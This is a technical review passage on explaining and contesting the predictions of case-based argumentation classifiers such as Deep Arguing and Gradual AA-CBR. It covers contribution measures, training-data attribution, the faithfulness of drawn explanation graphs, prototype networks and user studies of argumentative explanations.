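Accuracy can be misleading, as the results on COMPAS show. AF-CBA had the highest accuracy of the three on that dataset, at 67%, but the lowest macro F1. It could defend both outcomes for 86% of the defendants, and it predicted the more common class for them. About 66% of all the defendants belong to that class, so always predicting it would have been almost as accurate.

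Peters and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the program could defend exactly one outcome. On these cases, AF-CBA had a higher macro F1 than the tree and the forest on every dataset except the terrorist incidents. On COMPAS, for example, it scored 0.71, compared with 0.63 for the tree and 0.67 for the forest. This suggests that a one-sided set of precedents is a useful sign that a prediction is reliable. But AF-CBA's own output determined which cases were compared. Peters and colleagues could also have excluded the random forest's least confident predictions, but they did not.

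## Tracing a decision back to specific cases

In the attack-only method, a dispute tree leads from the prediction to the past cases behind it. A tree is not enough for the weighted methods, because many cases can affect a target at once and by different amounts. To trace one of their predictions, a person has to find out which cases kept their strength and how much each one affected the result.

### Ship or truck

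Gould and Toni trace how Deep Arguing classified one CIFAR-10 image as a ship. To explain why the prediction was not "truck", they draw only the part of the graph that contains the five stored ships, the five stored trucks, the two target arguments and the new image. They include only edges with an absolute weight above 0.25.

The new image attacks four of the five trucks as irrelevant. It attacks only one ship, the only one photographed from above. This leaves four ships and one truck. In this graph, ships attack trucks but no truck attacks a ship, so the remaining truck cannot weaken the ships. Two cases from each class also strongly attack the target arguments. Since the new image has weakened most of the trucks, the ship target is stronger than the truck target.

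A stored ship counts as relevant if the new image is more exceptional than it, so the four remaining ships are not necessarily the ones that look most like the new image. An irrelevance attack is too weak to appear in the drawing only if the new image has the higher number in at least 56 of the 64 places in the network's list. Gould and Toni observed that the ship that dropped out was photographed from above. The camera angle may be why it dropped out, but they did not test this with other ships photographed from above.

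The drawing shows edge weights as shades of colour, and Gould and Toni do not give the final strengths of the two targets. A reader can follow the direction of the argument, but cannot tell whether the ship target won narrowly or whether one stored ship was enough to decide the result. The drawing also omits the other eight classes, whose cases may have affected the result.

### One flower behind many predictions

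Gould and Toni show the graph that Gradual AA-CBR learned from Iris. It contains all 96 training flowers and three targets, so it could have up to 4,848 edges, but they draw only those with a weight above 0.1 in absolute value. Flower 28 attacks others especially strongly. Gould and Toni link this to the Class 2 target, which receives little attack or support. They suggest that the classifier may predict Class 2 by default, unless the new flower makes flower 28 irrelevant.

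If Gould and Toni are right, one training example, number 28, influences the prediction for a large share of all possible flowers. Someone checking the classifier should then look at that example first, in case its label or measurements are wrong. But the claim is an impression from a dense drawing. It could be tested by deleting number 28, rebuilding the graph and counting how many predictions change, but Gould and Toni do not report doing so.

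### Measuring what a case contributes

Several researchers have worked out ways to measure how much one argument contributes to the strength of another. Yin, Potyka and Toni (2023), in *Argument Attribution Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks (Technical Report)*, proposed scores for this purpose, and Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, compared four measures:

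- **Deletion:** remove the argument and see how much the strength of the other one changes.
- **Intrinsic deletion:** do the same, but first cut every attack and support that the argument receives, so that it gets no credit for help from its own supporters.
- **Gradient:** calculate how fast the other argument's strength changes as this argument's base score rises.
- **Shapley value:** add the argument to every possible subset of the remaining arguments and take a weighted average of the changes. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members.

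A classifier compares targets, so it is natural to explain the lead of one target over another. In *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026) measure a case's contribution to this lead as its contribution to the winning target minus its contribution to the losing one. They prove that only subtraction combines the two numbers in a way that meets three reasonable conditions. Swapping the targets must reverse the sign. A case that contributes nothing to the second target must keep its contribution to the first. The contribution to P's lead over Q must equal the contribution to P's lead over a third target plus the contribution to that target's lead over Q. The last condition also reduces computation, since with ten classes, nine comparisons per case are enough to calculate all 45.

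In the worked example, cases A and C have label P, case B has label Q, and the new case removes C's influence. Q wins by 0.40 to 0.12, a lead of 0.28. The table shows what each case contributes to this lead.

| Case | Deletion, graph rebuilt | Deletion, other edges unchanged | Gradient | Shapley value, graph rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.82 | −0.34 | −2.0 | −1.01 |
| B | +1.48 | +1.48 | +2.8 | +1.29 |
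| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B is the case most responsible for the prediction by every measure. Without it, nothing attacks A, which keeps its full 0.7, and P wins 1.2 to 0. C contributes nothing because the new case has cancelled it out. The gradient column shows rates, so raising B's base score by 0.01, for example, would increase Q's lead by 0.028. Only the Shapley values add up to Q's lead of 0.28.

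### Deletion also changes the edges

The table has two columns for deletion because removing A changes one of B's edges. Without A between B and target Q, B's support for Q rises from 0.2 to 1, and Q wins by 1.1 to 0. If the program removed A but kept the other weights, Q would win by only 0.62 to 0.

The standard measures keep the other weights fixed, because an ordinary QBAF has no rule that derives them from the arguments present. For a graph of cases, rebuilding the graph is a better way to find out how the classifier would have behaved without that case. More than half of A's effect on the lead comes from the weight that changed.

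Rebuilding the edges after deleting a case still leaves the choice of whether to recompute the targets. Deep Arguing places them at the average of the stored cases, so recomputing them after a deletion moves them slightly and changes every comparison with them. In the figures above, the targets stay fixed.

The measures also differ in how much computation they need. A program can calculate all the gradients in a single backward pass, as in training. Deletion requires one new graph for each case, which takes little computation with 50 cases. Exact Shapley values for 50 cases would require evaluating about 10¹⁵ subsets, so a program would have to estimate the values from a sample of them.

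### Where the measures disagree

In the worked example, all the measures agree on which class each case favours. This isn't guaranteed. Kampik and colleagues give an example, evaluated with DF-QuAD, in which one argument strengthens a supporter and two attackers of the argument of interest. If the first argument has strength *x*, the argument of interest ends with

0.5 − 0.5*x*(1 − *x*)

Deleting the first argument always returns the result to 0.5, so its contribution measured by deletion is negative. But when *x* is above 0.5, raising it slightly increases the result, so the gradient is positive. At *x* = 0.7, deletion gives −0.105 and the gradient is +0.2. The argument therefore counts as harmful by deletion and helpful by gradient, although both calculations are correct.

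Yin and colleagues found a similar conflict when comparing two targets. In a graph of four arguments, all with base scores of 0.5, the gradient and the Shapley value both give one argument a contribution of +1/8 to the first target's lead over the second. Deleting that argument increases the lead from 11/32 to 12/32, so its contribution by deletion is −1/32.

Kampik and colleagues list desirable properties for a measure and show that none of the four measures has them all. Only deletion always correctly predicts what would happen if the argument were absent. Only the gradient always correctly predicts the effect of a small change, and only Shapley values always add up to the total change in strength. The choice of measure therefore depends on the question. Deletion is the most direct one for someone who suspects that a stored case should not be in the casebase.

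Their analysis covers five gradual semantics on graphs without cycles, but not the version with a cutoff at zero that Gould and Toni use. With the cutoff, a case can have a gradient of 0 even though deleting it would change the prediction. If C applies to the new case after all, P wins by 1.38 to 0. Target Q's total is then well below zero, so a small change to any base score leaves its strength at 0, and every case has a gradient of 0 for Q. Yet deleting C would raise Q to 0.40 and reverse the prediction.

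Measuring one case at a time can also miss cases that matter together. Suppose the casebase held a second case with the same label, comparisons and base score as B. Q would win by 0.74 to 0. Deleting only one of them would still leave Q ahead, by 0.40 to 0.12, so neither seems necessary. Deleting both would give P the win by 1.2 to 0. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2025) extends the measures to sets of arguments for this kind of situation. With five cases per class, a program could easily try deleting every pair.

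### Why the comparison between classes matters

Explaining only the winning target's strength can hide the main reason for a prediction. In the worked example, deleting B lowers Q from 0.40 to 0 but raises P from 0.12 to 1.2. Nearly three quarters of B's effect on Q's lead over P therefore comes from weakening P, which a list of contributions to Q would leave out.

Yin and colleagues demonstrate the same problem with a bias they introduced deliberately. In the COMPAS records, which sort defendants into low, medium and high risk, they raised the label of about 70% of the African-American defendants in the two lower categories. They then trained a small neural network on the altered data and treated its neurons as arguments. For one defendant whom the network rated as medium risk, the gradient of race for "medium" was −0.02, the smallest in magnitude of the eight features, but the gradient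 of race for "medium" rather than "low" was 0.28, the largest.

Yin and colleagues repeated this for 141 African-American defendants. Race ranked 5.16 out of 8 on average in the explanations of a single class and 2.62 in the comparisons. The test favours the comparisons somewhat, because it included only defendants whose prediction fell from medium to low when the recorded race was changed. The arguments were features of a defendant rather than past cases, but the calculation would be the same for past cases, and a comparison suits the question of why one class beat another. They leave studies with users to future work.

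### Training images outside the graph

Gould and Toni trained Deep Arguing on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the graph holds 50 of them, or one in 800. A decision can be traced back only to those 50. The other 39,950 affected which images the program stored and how the network compares and weighs them, but they are not in the graph.

This limits what a trace can reveal. If hundreds of mislabelled training images make the network compare ships and trucks badly, all 50 stored images could still have correct labels. The attack-only method with its original subset order has no such hidden influence, because nothing is learned apart from the casebase. Deleting a past case and rebuilding the graph therefore gives exactly the classifier that would have existed without that case.

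Training-data attribution is the general name for methods that estimate how individual training examples affected a model's prediction. The most direct one is to train the model again without the example, which is too slow to repeat for tens of thousands of images. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. For Deep Arguing, the estimated change in one target's lead over another after removing a training example *z* would be

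(1/*n*) × *g*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples. The gradient *g*(*z*) describes how the loss on *z* changes with the network's parameters, and *g*(*x*) describes how the lead for the new case changes with them. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves as the parameters change. An example has a large influence if it moves the parameters in a direction that changes the lead for the new case but has little effect on the average training loss.

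The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, with the loss rising in every direction around it. Deep networks rarely meet this condition. *H* is also very large. A 32-layer ResNet has nearly half a million parameters, so its *H* would have about 200 billion entries, and programs have to approximate it.

Newer methods avoid *H* or simplify the problem. TracIn saves copies of the network during training and checks whether a training step on *z* would have moved each copy's prediction for the new case. TRAK compresses the gradients into shorter lists of numbers and averages the results over several trained networks. Another approach trains many networks on random subsets of the data and fits a simple formula that predicts the output from which examples were included. All of these methods score each training example. The scores could show which of the 39,950 images helped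 to make a stored ship relevant, but not why they did.

Deep Arguing has three features that complicate such an analysis:

- An analysis of the second training stage alone would miss whatever the training images contributed to the frozen ResNet.
- Influence functions normally assume that each training example has its own separate term in the loss. A stored case takes part in the graph for every input, so it affects every term.
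- Removing an image could change which images lie nearest the cluster centres. The program might then store a different image, and no gradient can predict such a jump.

For small datasets, retraining may be simpler. The Glioma dataset has about 537 training patients, and Deep Arguing needs only 32 passes through them. Someone could retrain the model once for each patient, leaving that patient out and using the same random start every time, and compare the effect of each removal with the contribution measured in the graph. Neither of Gould and Toni's papers includes such an analysis.

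### Contesting a decision

If a user thinks a prediction is wrong, they can dispute specific cases in the trace. Suppose an expert finds that B's label should have been P. The program can correct the label and rebuild the edges without retraining the network, and future predictions will then use the corrected case. The table shows how this and other changes would affect the worked example.

| Change to the casebase | Target P | Target Q | Prediction |
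|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.40 | Q |
| Delete A | 0 | 1.10 | Q |
| Delete B | 1.20 | 0 | P |
| Relabel B as P | 1.80 | 0 | P |
| Add a case like C that applies to the new case | 1.38 | 0 | P |

Relabelling B has a larger effect than deleting it, because B's attack on A becomes a support. However, the network learned its comparisons and base scores while B had the wrong label, and only retraining can remove that influence. Similarly, if a person wants their record deleted, taking it out of the graph stops it from acting as an argument but does not remove what the network learned from it. If the mislabelled example was never in the graph, correcting it without retraining does not change the classifier's decisions.

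The most obvious correction is to store the disputed input with the right label. In AA-CBR, this always works if no past case has the same features and the opposite outcome, because the stored case becomes the only nearest case and its outcome decides the prediction. In Deep Arguing, it has almost no effect on the prediction for that input, because a new case suppresses an identical stored one. A user who only wants to correct this one error would have to add a different case that is clearly less exceptional than the input.

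Any correction also affects other inputs, since they all share the same stored graph. Deleting B fixes this prediction, but other inputs may have needed B to be classified correctly. Storing a new case carries the same risk, as in AA-CBR's court example.

Some algorithms search for a change so that the user doesn't have to find one. Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024) point out that contribution scores explain an argument's strength but not how to change it, and they introduce an algorithm that looks for base scores that would produce the desired strength. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* extends the idea to the order of several arguments by strength, which suits a classifier that chooses between classes. Its search often succeeds on small layered graphs but does not always find a solution. In the worked example, lowering B's base score by slightly more than 0.1 is the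 smallest change to a single base score that would reverse the prediction.

*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the edge weights instead. Its algorithm calculates how sensitive an argument's strength is to each weight, changes all the weights a little in the right direction, and repeats until the strength is close to the desired value. In the worked example, weakening B's attack on A from −0.80 to about −0.57 would produce a tie.

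They tested the algorithm on random graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, with 100 graphs of each size, and it reached the desired strength every time. The test was fairly easy, because the desired strength was always the midpoint of the range that the argument could reach. The graphs were also artificial, and every weight could change independently. In a graph of cases, the weights come from comparisons between the cases, so an edited weight would no longer match its comparison. It is also unclear what evidence a user could offer that an attack should have a weight of −0.57. An expert can dispute a label by examining a mushroom or reading a patient's file, but base scores and edge weights have no such meaning outside the model.

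After several people have edited a casebase, a user may want to know which edit changed a particular prediction. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) compares the graph before and after a set of changes to find which of them caused two arguments to swap places. A set of changes is sufficient if it causes the swap by itself. A sufficient set is also a counterfactual explanation if undoing it restores the old order.

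Gould and Toni do not report deleting, relabelling or adding a case in a trained graph, so the effect of such corrections on real data is unknown. An experiment could mislabel some of the stored cases before training and check whether deletion or Shapley values identify them when a prediction is wrong. Correcting the labels without retraining would then show how many predictions improve and how many get worse.

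## Whether the explanations are faithful and understandable

Deep Arguing's complete graph is a faithful explanation, because the program computes the prediction from it. But the graph is very dense for image datasets, and the drawing Gould and Toni present as an explanation omits most of it. They do not test whether the part they draw would lead to the same prediction, or whether people understand it.

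### The complete graph

Deep Arguing computes every prediction through its argument graph, so the graph cannot be wrong about how it reached a prediction, as an explanation from a separate program could be. Gould and Toni also contrast Deep Arguing with graph neural networks, in which connected nodes also influence one another. Each node in those networks passes on a long list of unnamed numbers, whereas each argument in Deep Arguing has a single strength and each edge has a single weight.

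A person with the base scores, the edge weights and the new case's attacks could therefore repeat the final calculation by hand. On CIFAR-10, they would also have to stop after ten rounds, as the program does.

However, the last layer of an ordinary network is faithful in the same sense. On CIFAR-10, the plain network multiplies 64 features by learned weights and adds them up for each class. Anyone can check the sum, but it explains little because the features have no names. Deep Arguing's nodes are labeled photographs, which is an improvement, but the weights between them still come from a network. The graph can accurately show that the new image attacks a certain truck with weight −0.9, but not what in the two photographs led to that number.

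A faithful graph can also be an unnecessarily complicated explanation. Gradual AA-CBR assigns a class to each range of a single score, so a short table of those ranges would reproduce every prediction of the Iris classifier without using any of its 96 flowers.

### The part in the drawing

The CIFAR-10 graph has up to 1,725 edges among its 50 stored cases and ten targets, plus 60 attacks from the new image. Gould and Toni describe the full graph as complex. Keeping only ships and trucks leaves at most 77 edges, and the threshold of 0.25 then removes the weaker ones.

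Leaving out the other eight classes is partly justified. A stored frog attacks the ship target and the truck target with the same weight, because the two targets have the same characterisation and only other arguments for "frog" can block either attack. These attacks do not change the gap between the two targets' strengths unless one of the strengths falls to zero. But a frog can also attack the stored ships more strongly than the stored trucks. If it lies between two ships in the ordering, it also weakens the support between them, and the drawing then shows a weak support, or none, without showing the frog that caused this.

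Dropping the weaker edges is riskier. In the running example, the same threshold removes three edges: B's support for target Q and C's two edges to the targets. C has no strength left, so its edges make no difference, but without B's support Q's lead shrinks from 0.28 to 0.16. If B had a base score of 0.52 instead of 0.6, the cut would reverse the prediction:

| Base score of B | Complete graph | Edges above 0.25 only |
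|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Q wins, 0.40 to 0.12 | Q wins, 0.28 to 0.12 |
| 0.52 | Q wins, 0.32 to 0.26 | P wins, 0.26 to 0.22 |

The drawing of the CIFAR-10 graph may leave out many weak edges, and their effects can add up. The threshold for drawing edges also applies to irrelevance attacks, so a ship image with no attacks shown against it may have lost up to 0.25 of its strength.

A simple test of this would be to delete everything the drawing omits, keep the remaining weights as they are, and compute the strengths again. Repeating this for every test image would show how often the drawn part gives the same winner and how much of the winner's lead remains. The graphs are small, so the test would take little time. Gould and Toni do not report this test, even for the ship.

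Tests of faithfulness are rare in related work too. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviews prototype-based models in medical imaging. Of the 101 papers it analyses closely, 26 give explicit explanations based on cases or parts of images, and only four of those test whether the explanations are faithful.

### When the visible reasons are not enough

Recomputing the prediction shows whether the visible part leads to the same class when everything else is absent. A stricter test would check whether the visible part guarantees the prediction, whatever the rest may be. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) applies such a test to ProtoPNet, a widely used prototype network from 2019. ProtoPNet stores patches of training images and finds the best match for each one in a new image. It then computes a weighted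 sum of these similarities for each class and shows the user a fixed number of the strongest matches.

They illustrate the problem with two species of penguin. Suppose an image's strongest match is a royal penguin's beak, with a similarity of 8, and the network predicts "royal penguin" by 115 to 47. The explanation shows only the beak. Another image could match the beak equally well but also match two features of emperor penguins, with similarities of 6 and 7. The network would then predict "emperor penguin" by 137 to 115, but the explanation would be the same because the beak would still be the strongest match.

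Soria and colleagues calculated how many matches the network would have to show to rule this out. It needed 41.4 on average on CIFAR-10 and 239.3 on a dataset of 200 bird species. Ten were usually enough only on MNIST. Wrong predictions needed more matches than correct ones (61.9 against 36.9 on CIFAR-10), so a high number might be a sign of error. The standard is demanding because the guarantee must hold for every combination of similarities consistent with the ones shown, including some that real photographs may never produce.

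The drawing of the running example passes the simpler test but fails this one. It shows no attack by the new case on B, but it would also leave out an attack with a weight of −0.25. Such an attack would reduce B's strength to 0.35, and P would then win by 0.57 to 0.08 on the visible edges. A drawing could avoid this uncertainty by giving the final strengths and the total effect of the edges it leaves out. Here, one line stating that the omitted edges add 0.12 to Q would be enough.

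### What an attack between two photographs means

*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), citing research in cognitive science, argues that people classify things by comparing them with a typical member of a category, and that explanations should therefore present typical examples. The images Deep Arguing stores should often be typical because of how the program selects them. In the ship-or-truck example, Gould and Toni describe the cases that strongly attack the opposing target as the least exceptional, and so the most representative of their class.

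In the attack-only method, anyone can check that the attacker has all of its target's features and at least one more. The photographs in Deep Arguing are easy to understand, but the attacks between them are not. A ship attacks a truck because of a comparison between two learned lists of numbers, which a person cannot check by looking at the photographs. Gould and Toni conclude that the model has learned to treat ships as more exceptional than trucks, since no truck attacks a ship in their example. That may accurately describe an ordering based roughly on distance from the average image, but ships are not exceptions to trucks in any ordinary sense.

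Prototype networks face a similar difficulty, and researchers have studied it for longer. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether images that are similar to ProtoPNet are also similar to a person. They trained it to recognise bird species and ran two experiments:

- They added noise, too faint for a person to see, to parts of a photograph. The network had correctly matched a stored picture of a bird's head to the head in the photograph. With the noise, it matched the stored head to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity. It still predicted the right species.
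- They compressed the training images of half the species as low-quality JPEG files. When they later replaced a compressed test image with the original, its similarity to the stored patch dropped sharply, although the two versions looked almost the same. The network had come to rely on traces of compression, which its explanations did not reveal.

Someone has to design the noise in the first experiment, but the conditions in the second could easily arise by accident, for example if two hospitals save their scans in different formats. Hoffmann and colleagues present their results as a call for caution, not as a reason to abandon prototypes. They found that training on altered images made the matches more robust but somewhat reduced accuracy.

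*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a later survey of 53 papers on networks that compare parts of images, describes the difference between human and computed similarity as unresolved. A similarity score does not show whether colour, shape or texture produced it. Different training runs on the same data can also produce different prototypes. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) demonstrated a prototype network that classified birds with 85% accuracy although its reference images were all of cars.

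*Engram Memory Network* (2026) selects prototypes that look more like the input than the best earlier method's do, by an average of 17% across five datasets. But software judged the likeness, and the paper acknowledges that human judgements would be better. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist rated a ProtoPNet's prototypes and found about 88% of the malignant ones good, but only half of the benign ones acceptable.

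### How far this evidence applies to argument graphs

Deep Arguing also compares images through learned features, so a change that nobody notices, such as compression, could affect which stored cases the new image attacks. On CIFAR-10, reversing one of the 64 comparisons changes their average by 1/32. If a small change to a photograph reversed eight of them, an edge weight could change by 0.25, which is enough to make an edge appear in the drawing or disappear from it. Gould and Toni do not report how stable the comparisons are.

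Deep Arguing compares whole photographs rather than their parts, so it avoids ProtoPNet's problem of matching a head to a stomach. A more important difference is that ProtoPNet's explanations are based on resemblance, so a person can object that a stomach does not look like a head. An attack in Deep Arguing does not imply resemblance. Two very different photographs are therefore no evidence against the attack, but a person also has little basis for noticing a bad comparison.

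Elhadri and colleagues describe changing one property of an image, such as its colour, and checking whether the network still finds the match. A developer could test Deep Arguing in a similar way by recolouring the sea, mirroring the ship or replacing the background, and recording which edges change. If the attack on the ship photographed from above disappeared when the new image also showed a ship from above, that would give some support to Gould and Toni's remark about the camera angle.

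ProtoArgNet, which Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni introduced in 2023, combines prototypes and argumentation differently. It treats an ordinary neural network as an argument graph, with neurons as the arguments. Gould and Toni object that this does not turn the hidden neurons into meaningful concepts. The arguments in their own method, Deep Arguing, are easier to recognise because each is a labelled training example. But the objection applies equally to the hidden features that determine Deep Arguing's edges. ProtoArgNet is therefore an alternative to using whole cases as arguments, but one still needs to find out what the learned features represent.

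### Fifty cases or a thousand leaves

An explanation with 50 stored cases sounds easier to read than a decision tree with a thousand leaves. Gould and Toni limited their trees to ten levels because of this comparison.

To understand one prediction from the tree, a reader follows a single path of at most ten tests, such as whether a person is over 40. In the graph, any stored case may matter, and the reader also has to follow the relations between cases. A full tree with 1,024 leaves has 2,046 branches, but one prediction uses only ten of them. The 50-case graph can have nearly as many edges as the tree has branches, and a prediction may depend on hundreds of them. The reader also has to do arithmetic to work out their combined effect, whereas each test in a tree has a yes-or-no answer.

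In earlier papers, Toni and colleagues took a stricter view of how large an explanation can be. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2022) gives a path of 15 tests as an example of an explanation that is faithful but that people can't understand. In *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020) built a graph of 73 arguments to explain how a neural network classified a news article. They considered the graph quite large and chose to show users only the three strongest supporters and the three strongest attackers.

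The comparison with a tree works better for the ship-or-truck drawing, which has only 13 nodes, but nobody has checked whether that part of the graph is faithful. The problem is smaller for datasets with two classes, such as Adult or Glioma, because a reader could see the complete graph, which has ten stored cases, two targets, the new case and at most 77 edges. Readers can also compare the cases by named features such as age, although the edge weights still depend on a network.

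### Studies with people

An example from Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni supports showing conflicts between reasons instead of just listing them. A restaurant review says that nothing is better than the hot sausages there, and their classifier labels it positive. The positive word "better" contributes the most, +1.2, but the pattern "nothing" followed by a positive word contributes −0.9 and "nothing" alone contributes −0.4, which together more than cancel it. "Hot sausages" contributes only +0.5, but no other pattern counters it, so it does more to explain the result. A list sorted by size puts "better" first, whereas an argument graph can show that other patterns have cancelled it.

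Neither the Gradual AA-CBR paper nor the Deep Arguing paper includes a user study. The closest evidence on whether people benefit from these explanations comes from studies of other argumentative explanations.

Albini and colleagues recruited 72 people through an online marketplace for small tasks. The arguments were neurons in a text classifier, and word clouds showed which phrases activated each one. Participants nearly always linked a word cloud to a topic that its neuron strongly supported. They picked the phrase that best matched a word cloud 65.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Given only the strongest supporter and attacker, they identified the predicted topic in over 80% of cases. These results are encouraging for small extracts from a graph. But the researchers used only articles that the classifier had labelled with more than 95% confidence, so the study provides little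 evidence about close decisions.

A more recent study asked experts. For *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025), eight doctors from two German epilepsy departments read ten real patient cases. Each patient had briefly lost consciousness because of an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure. The doctors first gave their own diagnosis and then rated three short explanations of the correct one:

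- **Attribution:** two features of the patient make this diagnosis the most likely.
- **Counterfactual:** if certain features had been different, another diagnosis would have been more likely.
- **Exclusion:** certain features make the other diagnoses unlikely.

The doctors rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for comprehensibility, plausibility, completeness and whether they would use a similar one with a colleague. All three types were at least moderately comprehensible, with medians above 3. Attribution scored highest for comprehensibility and plausibility. Completeness ratings were low to moderate, and most doctors would not have used any of the explanations with a colleague.

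In interviews, the doctors said they had no information about how reliable the explanations were or how certain the prediction was. They also disliked getting the same types of explanation for easy and difficult cases. Some wanted more information, while others worried about having too much. Liedeker and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which clinicians sometimes preferred text to graphics.

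In their own explanations, the doctors most often called the patient a typical example of the diagnosis, and next most often excluded the alternatives. Deep Arguing offers something similar to both, since it stores examples and can contrast two classes. But the doctors gave the generated exclusions low ratings even though they often used exclusion themselves, so a familiar kind of explanation is not necessarily convincing. The study was small, and it tested sentences about symptoms, not graphs of past patients.

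An explanation should also help people notice mistakes, and high ratings would not show that it does. *EPIC* (2025), which explains image classifiers with prototypes, asked people to judge whether predictions were right. The explanations made them confident in the correct predictions, but they had difficulty identifying the wrong ones. Users of a graph could also miss a wrong prediction if they see four plausible ships and never question the attacks that removed the trucks.

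A study of Deep Arguing could show one group of people the new image and the stored photographs, and show a second group the same images along with the attacks, supports and final strengths. Both groups would judge whether the program's prediction was correct, and some of the predictions should be wrong. If the second group found no more of the errors than the first, the graph would not have helped people spot them. On tabular data, a third group could use a path through a decision tree.
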